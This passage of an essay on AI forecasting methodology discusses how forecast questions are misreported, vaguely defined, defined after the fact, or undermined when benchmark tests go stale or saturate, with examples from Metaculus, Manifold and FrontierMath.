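Forecasts about opinion are easy to misreport as well. If panelists expect 30% of their colleagues to call progress "rapid", that doesn't mean there is a 30% chance of rapid progress. Comments on *Introducing LEAP*, the Forecasting Research Institute's announcement of the panel, describe a presentation error involving this type of question. The institute revised its report after readers pointed out the error.

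The AI Futures Project's milestones depend on what a company would prefer, which outsiders can't easily observe because a company rarely has to choose between its whole research staff and its AI systems. The phrase "virtually all" is also open to interpretation. One reader of *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* asked whether TED-AI had to handle visual and spatial tasks, because the reader did not expect AI to match expert mechanical engineers or architects soon. The answer could determine whether the imaginary system's trouble with drawings disqualifies it.

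Some forecasts can't be checked until someone else supplies a definition. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* tries to make Anthropic's prediction of powerful AI falsifiable, and gives it about a 6% chance of coming true under the resulting definition. Because this definition was added after the prediction, Anthropic could reasonably reply that it had meant something slightly different.

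Fixed tests are much easier to judge, but they can stop measuring what they were meant to measure. The weakly general AI question refers to a Turing test of the kind that would win the Loebner Silver Prize, whose contest was last held in 2019. Traders in Manifold's *Is Metaculus' strong AGI question too weak?* put a 76% chance on Barnett's harder question being resolved by a system that the market's creator would not call AGI. Only a handful of people had traded, so the figure is weak evidence, but the worry is sensible because a developer could train a system for four published tests and neglect everything else.

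A test can also saturate: systems reach the top of the scale while the forecasting question is still open. In 2025 Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very difficult mathematics problems, by the end of 2026, and 97% in 2030. AI reached 94% by September 2026. For a question about the 2030 score, only six points remain to distinguish a slightly better model from one a thousand times better.

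A forecasting question about when a system will pass a test resolves as soon as one passes, even if everyone agrees by then that the test was too easy. Raising the pass mark at that point would be unfair to people who had forecast under the old one. The organisers can instead let the question resolve as written and open a second one with a harder test, as long as nobody treats the two dates as forecasts of the same event.
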